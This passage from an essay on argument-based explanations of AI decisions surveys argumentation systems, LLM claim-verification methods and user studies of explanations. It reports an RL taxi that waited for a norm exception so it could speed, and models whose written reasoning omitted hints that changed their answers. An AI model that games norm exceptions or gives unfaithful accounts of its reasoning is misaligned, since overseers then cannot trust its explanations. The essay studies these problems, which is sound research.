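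This trace should pass the removal test, because GORGIAS has no other way of reaching a decision. If we delete the planned rises, p2 no longer applies and the agent refuses. However, in the platform's basic mode, the trace starts from an unanalysed statement that the offer is "close" to the expected salary. If another program decided that 46,000 is close to 50,000, its reasons are not in the trace. A technical user can replace the statement with a formula, which adds that step to the trace. The trace also leaves out anything the agent does after consulting rAIson. The agent sends rAIson a situation and gets back the options that the policy allows. If there are two, the trace doesn't show how the agent chooses between them.

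Moraitis and colleagues work for the start-up that makes the platform, and they promise "absolute reliability" in its reasoning. That promise covers the inference from the policy to the decision but not the policy itself, so a developer who ranks r3 and r4 badly will get a bad decision with a faithful explanation. Moraitis and colleagues report no test of the explanations.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, also builds argumentation into an agent, but much earlier, during training. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and Alcaraz adds a judge that signals when the agent has broken a norm. The judge contains a model of each interested party, such as a taxi company and the police, and these models supply arguments about whether the norm applies.

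One norm forbids an autonomous taxi from stopping on the road. The company's model produces the counterargument that taxis may stop for customers. The police model produces an argument against this, that there is a parking space nearby. The judge computes the grounded extension, which contains the norm because the police model's argument defeats the company's. If the taxi has stopped on the road, the judge records a violation.

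From many such verdicts the agent learns to estimate how many violations each action will lead to, and it learns the expected reward separately. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting by the road and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

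The agent keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the one with the highest reward, so it drives at 50 km/h. When it chooses, it consults two sets of learned numbers and no arguments. The arguments affected only one of those sets.

Once training is over, the operator can disconnect the parties' models, and Alcaraz suggests doing so to keep their information private. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them and work out which norms applied, which would give them "hints" about why the taxi acted as it did. These would only be hints, because if we delete the parking space from the judge's facts after training, the judge's verdict changes but the taxi's learned numbers, and so its behaviour, stay the same. The one exception is that an operator can choose to mark a norm as on or off in the information the agent receives, and the agent learns to respond to that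 mark.

Alcaraz's simulations show that an agent's behaviour can contradict the outcome of the arguments. One version of the agent tolerated a single expected violation, and it drove across a pavement to earn a larger reward. It did this even though the judge had accepted the norm against driving on pavements, which faced no objections.

In another simulation, the taxi was not penalized for delay until it had picked up a passenger. The norm against speeding had an exception for late customers, and a passenger in the evening counted as late. The taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could speed without violating the norm. An investigator who reconnected the models would find that speeding was permissible because the customer was late. This describes the norm correctly but omits that the taxi had waited for the exception to apply.

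### Language models that write the arguments

Both of these systems need people to write the rules or norms. A language model can write arguments about almost anything, so several researchers have it write the arguments and use a formula to compute the verdict. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*. They point out that the program can recompute the verdict when a user adds or removes an argument, whereas most explanation methods only describe what an opaque model has already done.

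Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, apply the method to judging whether claims are true. They prompt a model to write one argument for the claim and one against it, then to rate how convincing each argument is on a scale from 0 to 1. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of those two arguments.

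The formula first combines the arguments on each side. If their strengths are v₁, …, vₙ, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Let s be the combined support, a the combined attack, and v₀ the score the claim starts with. The final score is

- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a), if support is at least as strong as attack
- v₀ − v₀(a − s), if attack is stronger

The program labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. For the test claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model gave the supporting argument a strength of 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it ends at 0.575. In the published example, it ends at 0.75, which these strengths produce only if the claim starts at about 0.71.

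Freedman and colleagues tested two ways of setting the starting score, using either a fixed 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim. With a fixed score, the result depends only on the arguments, but when the score is the model's confidence, that confidence may also affect the result. For example, a claim that starts at 0.9, with a supporting argument of 0.4 and an opposing one of 0.8, ends at 0.54, so the program classifies it as true even though the opposing argument is twice as strong as the supporting one.

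The three test sets contained 500 claims each, half of them true. They covered common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. Freedman and colleagues compared their method with asking the model directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out steps before it answers. These are some of the accuracies with one argument on each side:

| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
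|---|---|---|---|---|
| misconceptions, Mixtral | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| general reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| medicine, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought while also giving faithful explanations. But this holds mainly for the version that starts from the model's own confidence. That version beat the neutral one in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and test set. The extra accuracy comes from the confidence number, and the program produces no argument for that number. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might do better at every step.

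The formula itself is completely open to inspection. Freedman and colleagues prove that adding or strengthening a supporting argument never lowers the claim's score, and that adding or strengthening an opposing argument never raises it. In one case the program wrongly rejected a claim because of an opposing argument that scored 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, and the program would then accept the claim.

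This makes the last step faithful, but the graph doesn't show why the model wrote those two arguments rather than others, or why it gave one of them a score of 0.85. The model may score an argument highly because the argument is good, or because whatever would have led it to answer "true" directly also raises the score. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking each argument to the passage it came from, which would help readers catch invented evidence but would not explain the scores.

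Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, try to make the scores more reliable. They object that a model that scores each argument on its own has nothing to compare it with. In their system, a judge model also compares each supporting argument with each opposing one and picks the more persuasive. A statistical model like those used to rank tournament players then converts the results into a strength for each argument. ART averages these strengths with the scores from judging each argument alone, then applies a formula much like the one above.

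The paper's conclusion presents ART as consistently more accurate than the alternatives, but the results for the largest model it tested, Llama 3.3 70B, don't support this. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Freedman and colleagues' method | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | 76.0 | 74.3 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| general reasoning | 81.0 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
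| misconceptions | 81.6 | 83.6 | 68.4 | 79.4 |

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that chain of thought often does better than ART with larger models, and suggest that the extra arguments add noise. ART did better with smaller models. With Mixtral, it got 78.0 per cent of the claims about misconceptions right, compared with 66.6 per cent when Mixtral was asked directly. But Llama 3.3 70B judged the arguments in that comparison, and ART's score fell to 61.6 per cent when Mixtral judged its own. Asking Llama directly was more accurate than any version of ART in the main comparison, on all three sets of claims.

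An organisation that wants both accuracy and an explanation therefore has to compromise. It can use ART's verdict, which follows from the arguments, and accept seven more errors per hundred medical claims. Or it can use the direct answer and show ART's arguments beside it, even though the model didn't use those arguments to reach that answer.

The tournament also moves the opaque step to the comparison, where a judge model picks one argument over another without outputting a reason. Most of these experiments used one argument on each side, so the tournament was a single comparison. In the version that ignores the isolated scores, ART's formulas then give the preferred argument a strength close to 1 and the other a strength close to 0. This pushes the claim's score almost to 1 or 0, so the verdict matches the judge model's pick.

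Dung's semantics can leave just as much undecided when a program assigns the attacks mechanically. In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. One agent might propose allowing 500 milliseconds to check sensor data, and another might object that the system needs an answer within 30. Each proposal, critique and refinement becomes an argument. A critique always attacks the proposal, and a refinement always attacks both the proposal and the critique.

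If a proposal receives one critique and one refinement, nothing attacks the refinement, so the grounded extension always accepts it, even if it ignored the critique completely. A language model can add further attacks between different negotiations, and these can change the result. The graph accurately records who replied to whom, but the quality of each reply depends on the model that wrote it. Cheng and colleagues call their argumentation layer a "transparent overlay" because the requirements kept their intended meaning about as well with the layer as without it. This is a merit, as they claim, if the aim is to preserve meaning, but it also suggests that the negotiation had already determined most of the result.

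### Graphs made from finished text

A program can also wait until a language model has finished writing and then extract an argument from the text. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, do this for risk assessments. A panel of language-model agents, each with its own speciality, discusses what could go wrong with a system and writes a report. Other programs then turn the report into a graph:

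1. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini marks the passages that make a claim or give a reason.
2. A smaller model takes these passages in pairs and decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither.
3. An argumentation program looks for sets of passages that can stand together and answer the attacks on them.
4. If the user has supplied a list of known facts, the program flags every passage that a fact contradicts and sends it back to the panel for revision.

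The paper's most striking figure is a macro F1 of 94.44 for marking passages, 5.7 points above the best earlier result on the same data. F1 combines the share of marked words that were right with the share of the right words that the program found. "Macro" means that the score is averaged over the kinds of label, such as the start or the end of a passage. The program was tested on student essays that people had already annotated.

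The figure measures how well a program agrees with human readers about where the arguments in an essay begin and end. Students wrote the essays, and the test involved no agent's decision. A program could score 100 on this test and still extract from an agent's report reasons that had no influence on the agent's recommendation.

The figure also doesn't cover the links between passages, which make up the graph's structure. Cakar and Kristensson used another collection, of about 290 short texts, for those links. The model they deployed reached a macro F1 of 0.79 and labelled about 80 per cent of the pairs correctly. If errors were independent, all five links in a chain would be correct only about one time in three.

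Cakar and Kristensson do not claim to show what happens inside the model, and they think nobody needs to. They write that "Humans are black boxes". We cannot observe the neurons of a doctor or an engineer, but society manages by asking people for arguments that others can check. They want to hold machines to the same standard, whatever process produced the text.

This is a good answer when the question is whether a conclusion is sound. If a report warns that a cold start could delay a safety system and gives its reasons, an engineer can check those reasons without knowing who or what wrote them, just as a mathematician can check a proof by an unknown author.

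It is a weaker answer when the question is what drove a decision, and society does not rely on people's own accounts to settle that question. An employer who rejects an applicant can usually give respectable reasons, but these can hide the real ones. Researchers who study discrimination therefore apply the removal test to people by sending employers matching applications under different names and comparing the replies.

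### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Similar experiments on language models found the same gap. Freedman and colleagues and Wadhwa and colleagues both cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others as a reason to distrust chain of thought. Turpin's group added irrelevant cues to multiple-choice questions, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The cues lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible reasoning for their wrong answers without mentioning the cue.

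Researchers at Anthropic ran a related experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In most of these cases, then, the reasoning left out something the researchers knew had changed the answer. Newer models may mention hints more or less often.

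A graph extracted from such reasoning would also omit it, however accurately the program parsed the text. The finding is also a problem for the two groups that cite it. In their systems a formula calculates the verdict, but a language model writes the arguments and supplies their strengths, and a planted cue could influence both. An engineer could test for this by adding "my professor believes this" to a claim and asking for the arguments and scores again. If the supporting argument's score rose and no argument mentioned the professor, the graph would be missing the reason for the change, even though the formula had calculated the verdict correctly.

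### Consistency and minimality in these systems

None of these systems adopts the strict definition of an argument that DeLP uses:

| System | Consistency | Minimality |
|---|---|---|
| rAIson | developers declare which options exclude each other; no stated condition on a single argument | no stated condition |
| Alcaraz's taxi | accepted arguments may not attack one another | not required |
| Freedman and colleagues' method | not required; both sides keep a strength | not required |
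| ART | not required; both sides keep a strength | not required |
| Cakar and Kristensson's graphs | accepted passages may not attack one another | not required; the program looks for large sets |

Even when accepted arguments are not allowed to attack one another, the program can apply that rule only to attacks that have been identified. If Cakar and Kristensson's classifier misses a contradiction between two passages, both can end up in the same accepted set.

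Neither condition would make an explanation faithful, since the robot that chose first and argued afterwards could print a consistent and minimal tree. But minimality would make unfaithfulness easier to detect, because removing any rule from the tree should change the decision unless a second argument supports the same decision. If an engineer deletes a sentence from a language model's paragraph and the decision stays the same, the engineer can't tell whether the sentence was padding or the model never relied on the paragraph at all.

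## What readers understand of argument-based explanations

A faithful explanation is useful only if people can follow it. Researchers who design argumentation systems often expect this to be easy. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Argumentation*, say that the rules for accepting arguments are meant to be intuitive even to people who have never studied them. But *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) says that people often need significant training to use argument diagrams.

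Most experiments on argument-based explanations test how people judge an exchange of objections. Few show readers the tree inside an argument, and even fewer test whether an explanation helps people make better decisions.

### Whether a defended argument recovers

In Dung's method, an argument whose only attacker has been defeated is as acceptable as one that nobody attacked. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people agree. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and showed them sets of three short arguments, such as these:

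- A: Alex's car will halt, because its battery isn't working.
- B: The battery is working, because someone changed it today.
- C: Nobody changed the battery today, because the garage was closed.

Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Over six such sets, the average rating was 5.9 when they saw A alone, 4.0 when they also saw the objection, B, and 5.2 when they saw A, B and the defence. The defence reversed about two thirds of the drop caused by the objection.

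Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the test online in three experiments with 390 volunteers. In the first, the average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after the defence. In the second, participants saw all three arguments at once and gave similar ratings. In the third, they first read the general rules behind the arguments, for example that a car will halt if its battery is not working. Their ratings were higher overall, but A's rating still did not recover completely.

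Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection makes people think of others, even if someone answers the first. Their data also fit another explanation. When 18 other people rated B's conclusion, C lowered the average only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. These readers seem to have been unsure whether the battery works, and someone unsure of that can reasonably have some doubt about A.

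Participants may also have seen attacks that the experimenters did not intend. The experimenters meant C to attack B, but not the reverse. But if someone did change the battery today, the closed garage evidently didn't prevent it, so a reader could use B's premise to attack C. As Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out, if B and C attack each other, the grounded extension contains none of the three arguments. Participants who gave A a low rating may therefore have followed the formal rules but read the example differently.

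Rahwan and colleagues conclude that a program arguing with people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. This advice is sensible for persuasion but bad for explanation. The trees that García, Chesñevar and colleagues use as explanations deliberately show objections. A reader who sees these objections may be less confident than one who sees only the winning argument, and that lower confidence may be justified.

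In a second study with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues gave some participants an argument with two defenders that contradicted each other. The argument was that Cody can't escape by flying, because Cody doesn't fly. The objection was that Cody is a bird, and the two defenders were that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Participants' confidence in the argument recovered about as much as it did with a single defender. Each of the two preferred extensions contains the argument, but the grounded extension is empty, so a program that uses the grounded extension would not draw a conclusion that readers find fairly convincing.

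### Preferences and background knowledge

The arguments in those studies had a single step each and did not come from a formal set of rules. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren started from strict and defeasible rules in Prakken and Sartor's system and wrote up the resulting disputes by hand in plain English. Of the 366 people who began the experiment online, 199 failed an English test and 161 finished. Each read one text and said whether the first speaker was right, the second was right, or they couldn't tell.

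In one text, a politician says that a region's citizens will be poorer if it becomes independent. A financial expert then presents a document that shows they will not. The formal system prefers the expert's argument, so the second speaker wins. In the extended version, a moderator adds that more recent research disputes the document, and the formal verdict becomes undecided. Cerutti and colleagues wrote a basic and an extended version for each of four topics. These are the percentages of readers who chose the formal verdict:

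| Topic | Basic version (second speaker is right) | Extended version (can't tell) |
|---|---|---|
| weather forecast | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| politics | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| buying a car | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| romance | 68.8 | 16.0 |

The paper reports that the majority agreed with the formal system in both versions. This is correct for the basic texts, where 48 of 77 readers agreed. For the extended texts, the percentages work out to 40 of 84 readers, the largest group but less than half. The shortfall comes mainly from the romance text, where only 4 of 25 readers were undecided, while 12 sided with the first speaker and 9 with the second.

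The basic texts about the weather, the car and the romance have the same logical form, but readers treated them differently. Almost half of those who read the weather text said they couldn't tell, and most of them gave reasons from their own knowledge, for example that forecasts are often wrong. The formal rules contained nothing about the accuracy of forecasts.

The basic romance text is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the argument as an explanation. More than two thirds of its readers agreed with the formal system's verdict. In that system, the second speaker wins only because of a preference for that speaker's argument. But when Cerutti and colleagues asked readers whether the second speaker was more trustworthy, the median agreement was 2 out of 7, and the median rating for the statement's relevance was also 2. For the car text, both medians were 6.5. The romance readers had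 reached the same conclusion as the system, but not for the same reason. If they had seen the system's argument, they might have accepted its decision but not its explanation.

### Larger disputes and personal values

Readers may also disagree about which arguments attack which. In 2018 Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter asked people how far they agreed with the statements in dialogues and how they thought the statements were related. They concluded that a model of human reasoning has to allow for uncertainty about both. A reader who misses an attack in a dialectical tree, or sees one that the program didn't record, is in effect evaluating a different tree from the program's.

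Cramer and Guillaume (2018) had participants discuss the arguments in groups. In 2019 they used larger disputes, of three to eight arguments, and showed participants a diagram of the attacks as well as the text. Some participants followed a simple strategy that matched the grounded extension, and others followed a more demanding one that matched CF2, which differs from Dung's methods mainly when arguments attack one another in a circle. In a circle of three arguments, Dung's preferred semantics accepts none of them, while CF2 lets a reasoner choose any one, so two careful readers can reach different verdicts from the same diagram.

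Some people don't seem to apply formal rules for accepting arguments at all. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* describes experiments by Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus in which a significant share of people accepted arguments that attack each other. None of Dung's extensions allows this. Rosenfeld and Kraus think some participants wanted to appear impartial by giving credit to both sides.

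The same paper reports four new experiments with students in Argentina. In the first, 64 undergraduates considered the case of Martina, a diabetic who has lost her insulin and enters an acquaintance's empty house to take some. They read arguments about saving her life and about respecting property, and said which arguments were incompatible, which defeated which, and which won. Across the experiments, students tended to accept the arguments that promoted the values they cared about, regardless of which attacks they had noticed. If engineers behave the same way, an engineer who values safety far more than punctuality may reject the robot's argument for entering the aisle even though the tree contains an answer to every objection.

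All these experiments tested the exchange of objections, presented either as short arguments or as a text made from them. Cerutti et al. (2019) called the results of such studies far from conclusive. The participants also judged arguments about invented situations and did not have to use an explanation of a program's decision.

### Auditors and doctors

In 1995 Richard Ye and Paul Johnson asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered three kinds of explanation. A trace showed the rules that led to a conclusion, a justification gave the reasons behind a rule, and a strategy explanation described the system's overall plan for solving the problem. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the greatest effect.

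Of these experiments, Ye and Johnson's comes closest to testing the tree inside an argument, because a trace contains much the same information. The result supports Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's chains of rules left out what doctors and students needed. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, and a good justification can also make people accept a wrong conclusion.

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier system by Adela Grando and others that used an ASPIC platform to explain why patients had responded unexpectedly to treatment. Clinicians compared its output with that of an older version that gave fewer explanations, and in some situations they preferred the older version. They also preferred text to diagrams.

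Liedeker and colleagues carried out their own study with eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness and gave their own diagnosis for each. They then rated three kinds of argument for the diagnosis:

- an argument from two features of the case that support the diagnosis
- a counterfactual argument, which describes what would have pointed to each of the other two diagnoses
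- an exclusion argument, which gives reasons for ruling out the other two

The physicians found the first kind the easiest to understand and the most plausible. For most cases, though, they would not have used any of the three to explain the diagnosis to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for simple and difficult cases.

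The low scores for exclusion arguments are odd, because the physicians often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations. Sometimes they did only that, and sometimes they added another point, such as a remark that the case was typical. Liedeker and colleagues believe that making the generated arguments more specific to each case could improve them. The low scores may therefore reflect how little detail the template included about the case rather than the form of the argument, though a study with eight participants cannot confirm this.

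These arguments were short texts made from the output of a statistical model, with no intermediate conclusions. They were also not entirely faithful to the model. If one of the two most influential features was not on a list of those that medical experts considered relevant, the program replaced it with a less influential one that was. This may have made the explanations more plausible to physicians, but it hid cases where the model relied on something a physician would have questioned.

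*PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study of medical question answering in which explanations organised as arguments helped people more than free-form text did.

### Understanding, trust and better decisions

Readers can trust an explanation they don't understand, and even those who understand it may not make better decisions. Suppose engineers review 100 of the robot's decisions, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, they accept 50 of the right decisions and 12 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 62 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. They now accept 86 decisions instead of 62, which looks like a success if the aim is trust. But they judge 68 decisions correctly in both cases, because the explanations lead them to accept 12 more right decisions and 12 more wrong ones.

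Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, distinguished how well people think they understand an explanation from how well they actually understand it. They studied explanations of QCancer, a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. These explanations show how important each symptom or risk factor is. They are not arguments, although some of the researchers also work on argumentation.

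One study compared two ways of measuring a feature's importance. SHAP averages the feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Occlusion-1 changes the feature to a healthy value and measures how much the predicted risk changes, much like the removal test for arguments. One invented patient had a predicted risk of 31.9 per cent. According to Occlusion-1, her difficulty swallowing added 30.8 percentage points and her age 28.7. Together these figures exceed the total risk, so a reader who takes them for shares of it has misunderstood the explanation, even if it seems clear.

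Participants saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or a text. Both the public and the students rated Occlusion-1 higher than SHAP for understanding and trust, by roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. The study found no evidence that they did better with Occlusion-1. The public did not reliably beat chance with either method, and the students reliably beat it only with Occlusion-1.

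So people felt that they understood the simpler explanation better and trusted it more, but they didn't show better understanding. Format also affected their ratings. When Rago and colleagues compared the versions separately, only the text was reliably rated as better understood than the SHAP chart. The public also reliably trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the students reliably trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more. A program that turns its tree into fluent prose might therefore gain trust from the prose alone.

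Two other studies, neither of which used arguments, also suggest that trust follows the feeling of understanding more closely than actual understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised perceived understanding and perceived trust, and people whose perceived understanding rose more also gained more trust. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), 46 people received an explanation of a contact-tracing app and took a comprehension test. Those who scored higher were no more likely to trust the app.

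Studies of actual decisions are rarer, and their results are mixed. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier study in which British general practitioners changed their decisions about referring a patient only 3 per cent of the time after seeing QCancer's estimates, but the changed decisions were closer to clinical guidelines. In a follow-up, adding a chart that explained the estimate improved neither trust in the program nor use of its advice. In another study, intensive-care doctors prescribed no better with an explanation than with the prediction alone, and how well they said they understood the explanation was unrelated to how much it affected their decisions. Lee and others, however, found that interactive explanations increased both trust and accuracy among health professionals. That result gives some support to explanations that let the user ask questions, but the explanations in the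 study were not formal arguments.

None of the studies of arguments described here shows that argument-based explanations helped people make better decisions. In law, where supporters of argumentation make some of their strongest claims, Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in judicial settings among the open challenges.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the size of an argument's tree, its minimality or the display of its subarguments, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. The dispute over whether arguments should be minimal has therefore gone on without evidence about whether minimality helps readers.

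Designers have to assume which explanations will suit which readers. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) gives the example of a financial adviser who recommends bonds. The adviser can say only that bonds offer stability and low risk, or add that the stability comes from regular income and the low risk from diversity. A still longer version presents the recommendation as a dispute between a proponent and an opponent. Fan and Toni intend the shorter versions for users who don't need to understand how the program chose, and the dispute for users who do. That seems reasonable, but an experiment could check whether the second group learns more from the dispute.

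Such an experiment could use the warehouse robot. Engineers would review a series of its decisions, some of them wrong because of a planted error, such as an outdated map or an objection that the robot failed to consider. One group would see only the decisions. The others would also see explanations that differ in one respect at a time:

| Feature | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Subarguments | facts and conclusion only; the same argument with every intermediate conclusion |
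| Minimality | a minimal argument; an argument with the same conclusion and parts that could be dropped |
| Size | minimal arguments with 3, 15 and 30 rules |
| Layout | a tree that repeats shared parts; a graph that shows each part once |
| Objections | the winning argument alone; the same argument with the objections and replies |

To compare the layouts, researchers need an argument that uses some conclusions repeatedly. The doubling argument with 15 rules, for example, takes 125 statements as a tree but 16 as a graph. The comparison could follow *ReTrace* (2025), which compares two visual displays of a language model's reasoning with plain text and measures comprehension, trust and workload. Because padding also makes an argument longer, the comparison of minimal and padded arguments could include a minimal argument as long as the padded one, to separate the effect of padding from that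 of length.

To test understanding, the researchers could ask engineers what the robot would do if one fact were different. Suppose it can learn that the aisle is passable from either the map or the camera. An engineer who sees the redundant tree, which uses both sources, might wrongly expect the robot to stay out if the camera failed, even though the map is enough for it to enter. An engineer who sees only the minimal argument from the map would get this question right, but might wrongly expect the robot to stay out if the map were missing. Showing only one minimal argument could therefore correct one mistake and cause another, so another group should see both the map argument and the camera argument.

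The researchers would measure trust separately, by asking the engineers for a rating before they learn which decisions were wrong. They would measure judgement by counting how many right decisions the engineers accept and how many wrong ones they reject. Vasileiou and colleagues also ask how easily people find and correct mistakes in the arguments, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than working independently. The same experiment could answer both questions, but the second would require another group of engineers to make the decisions without the robot's help.
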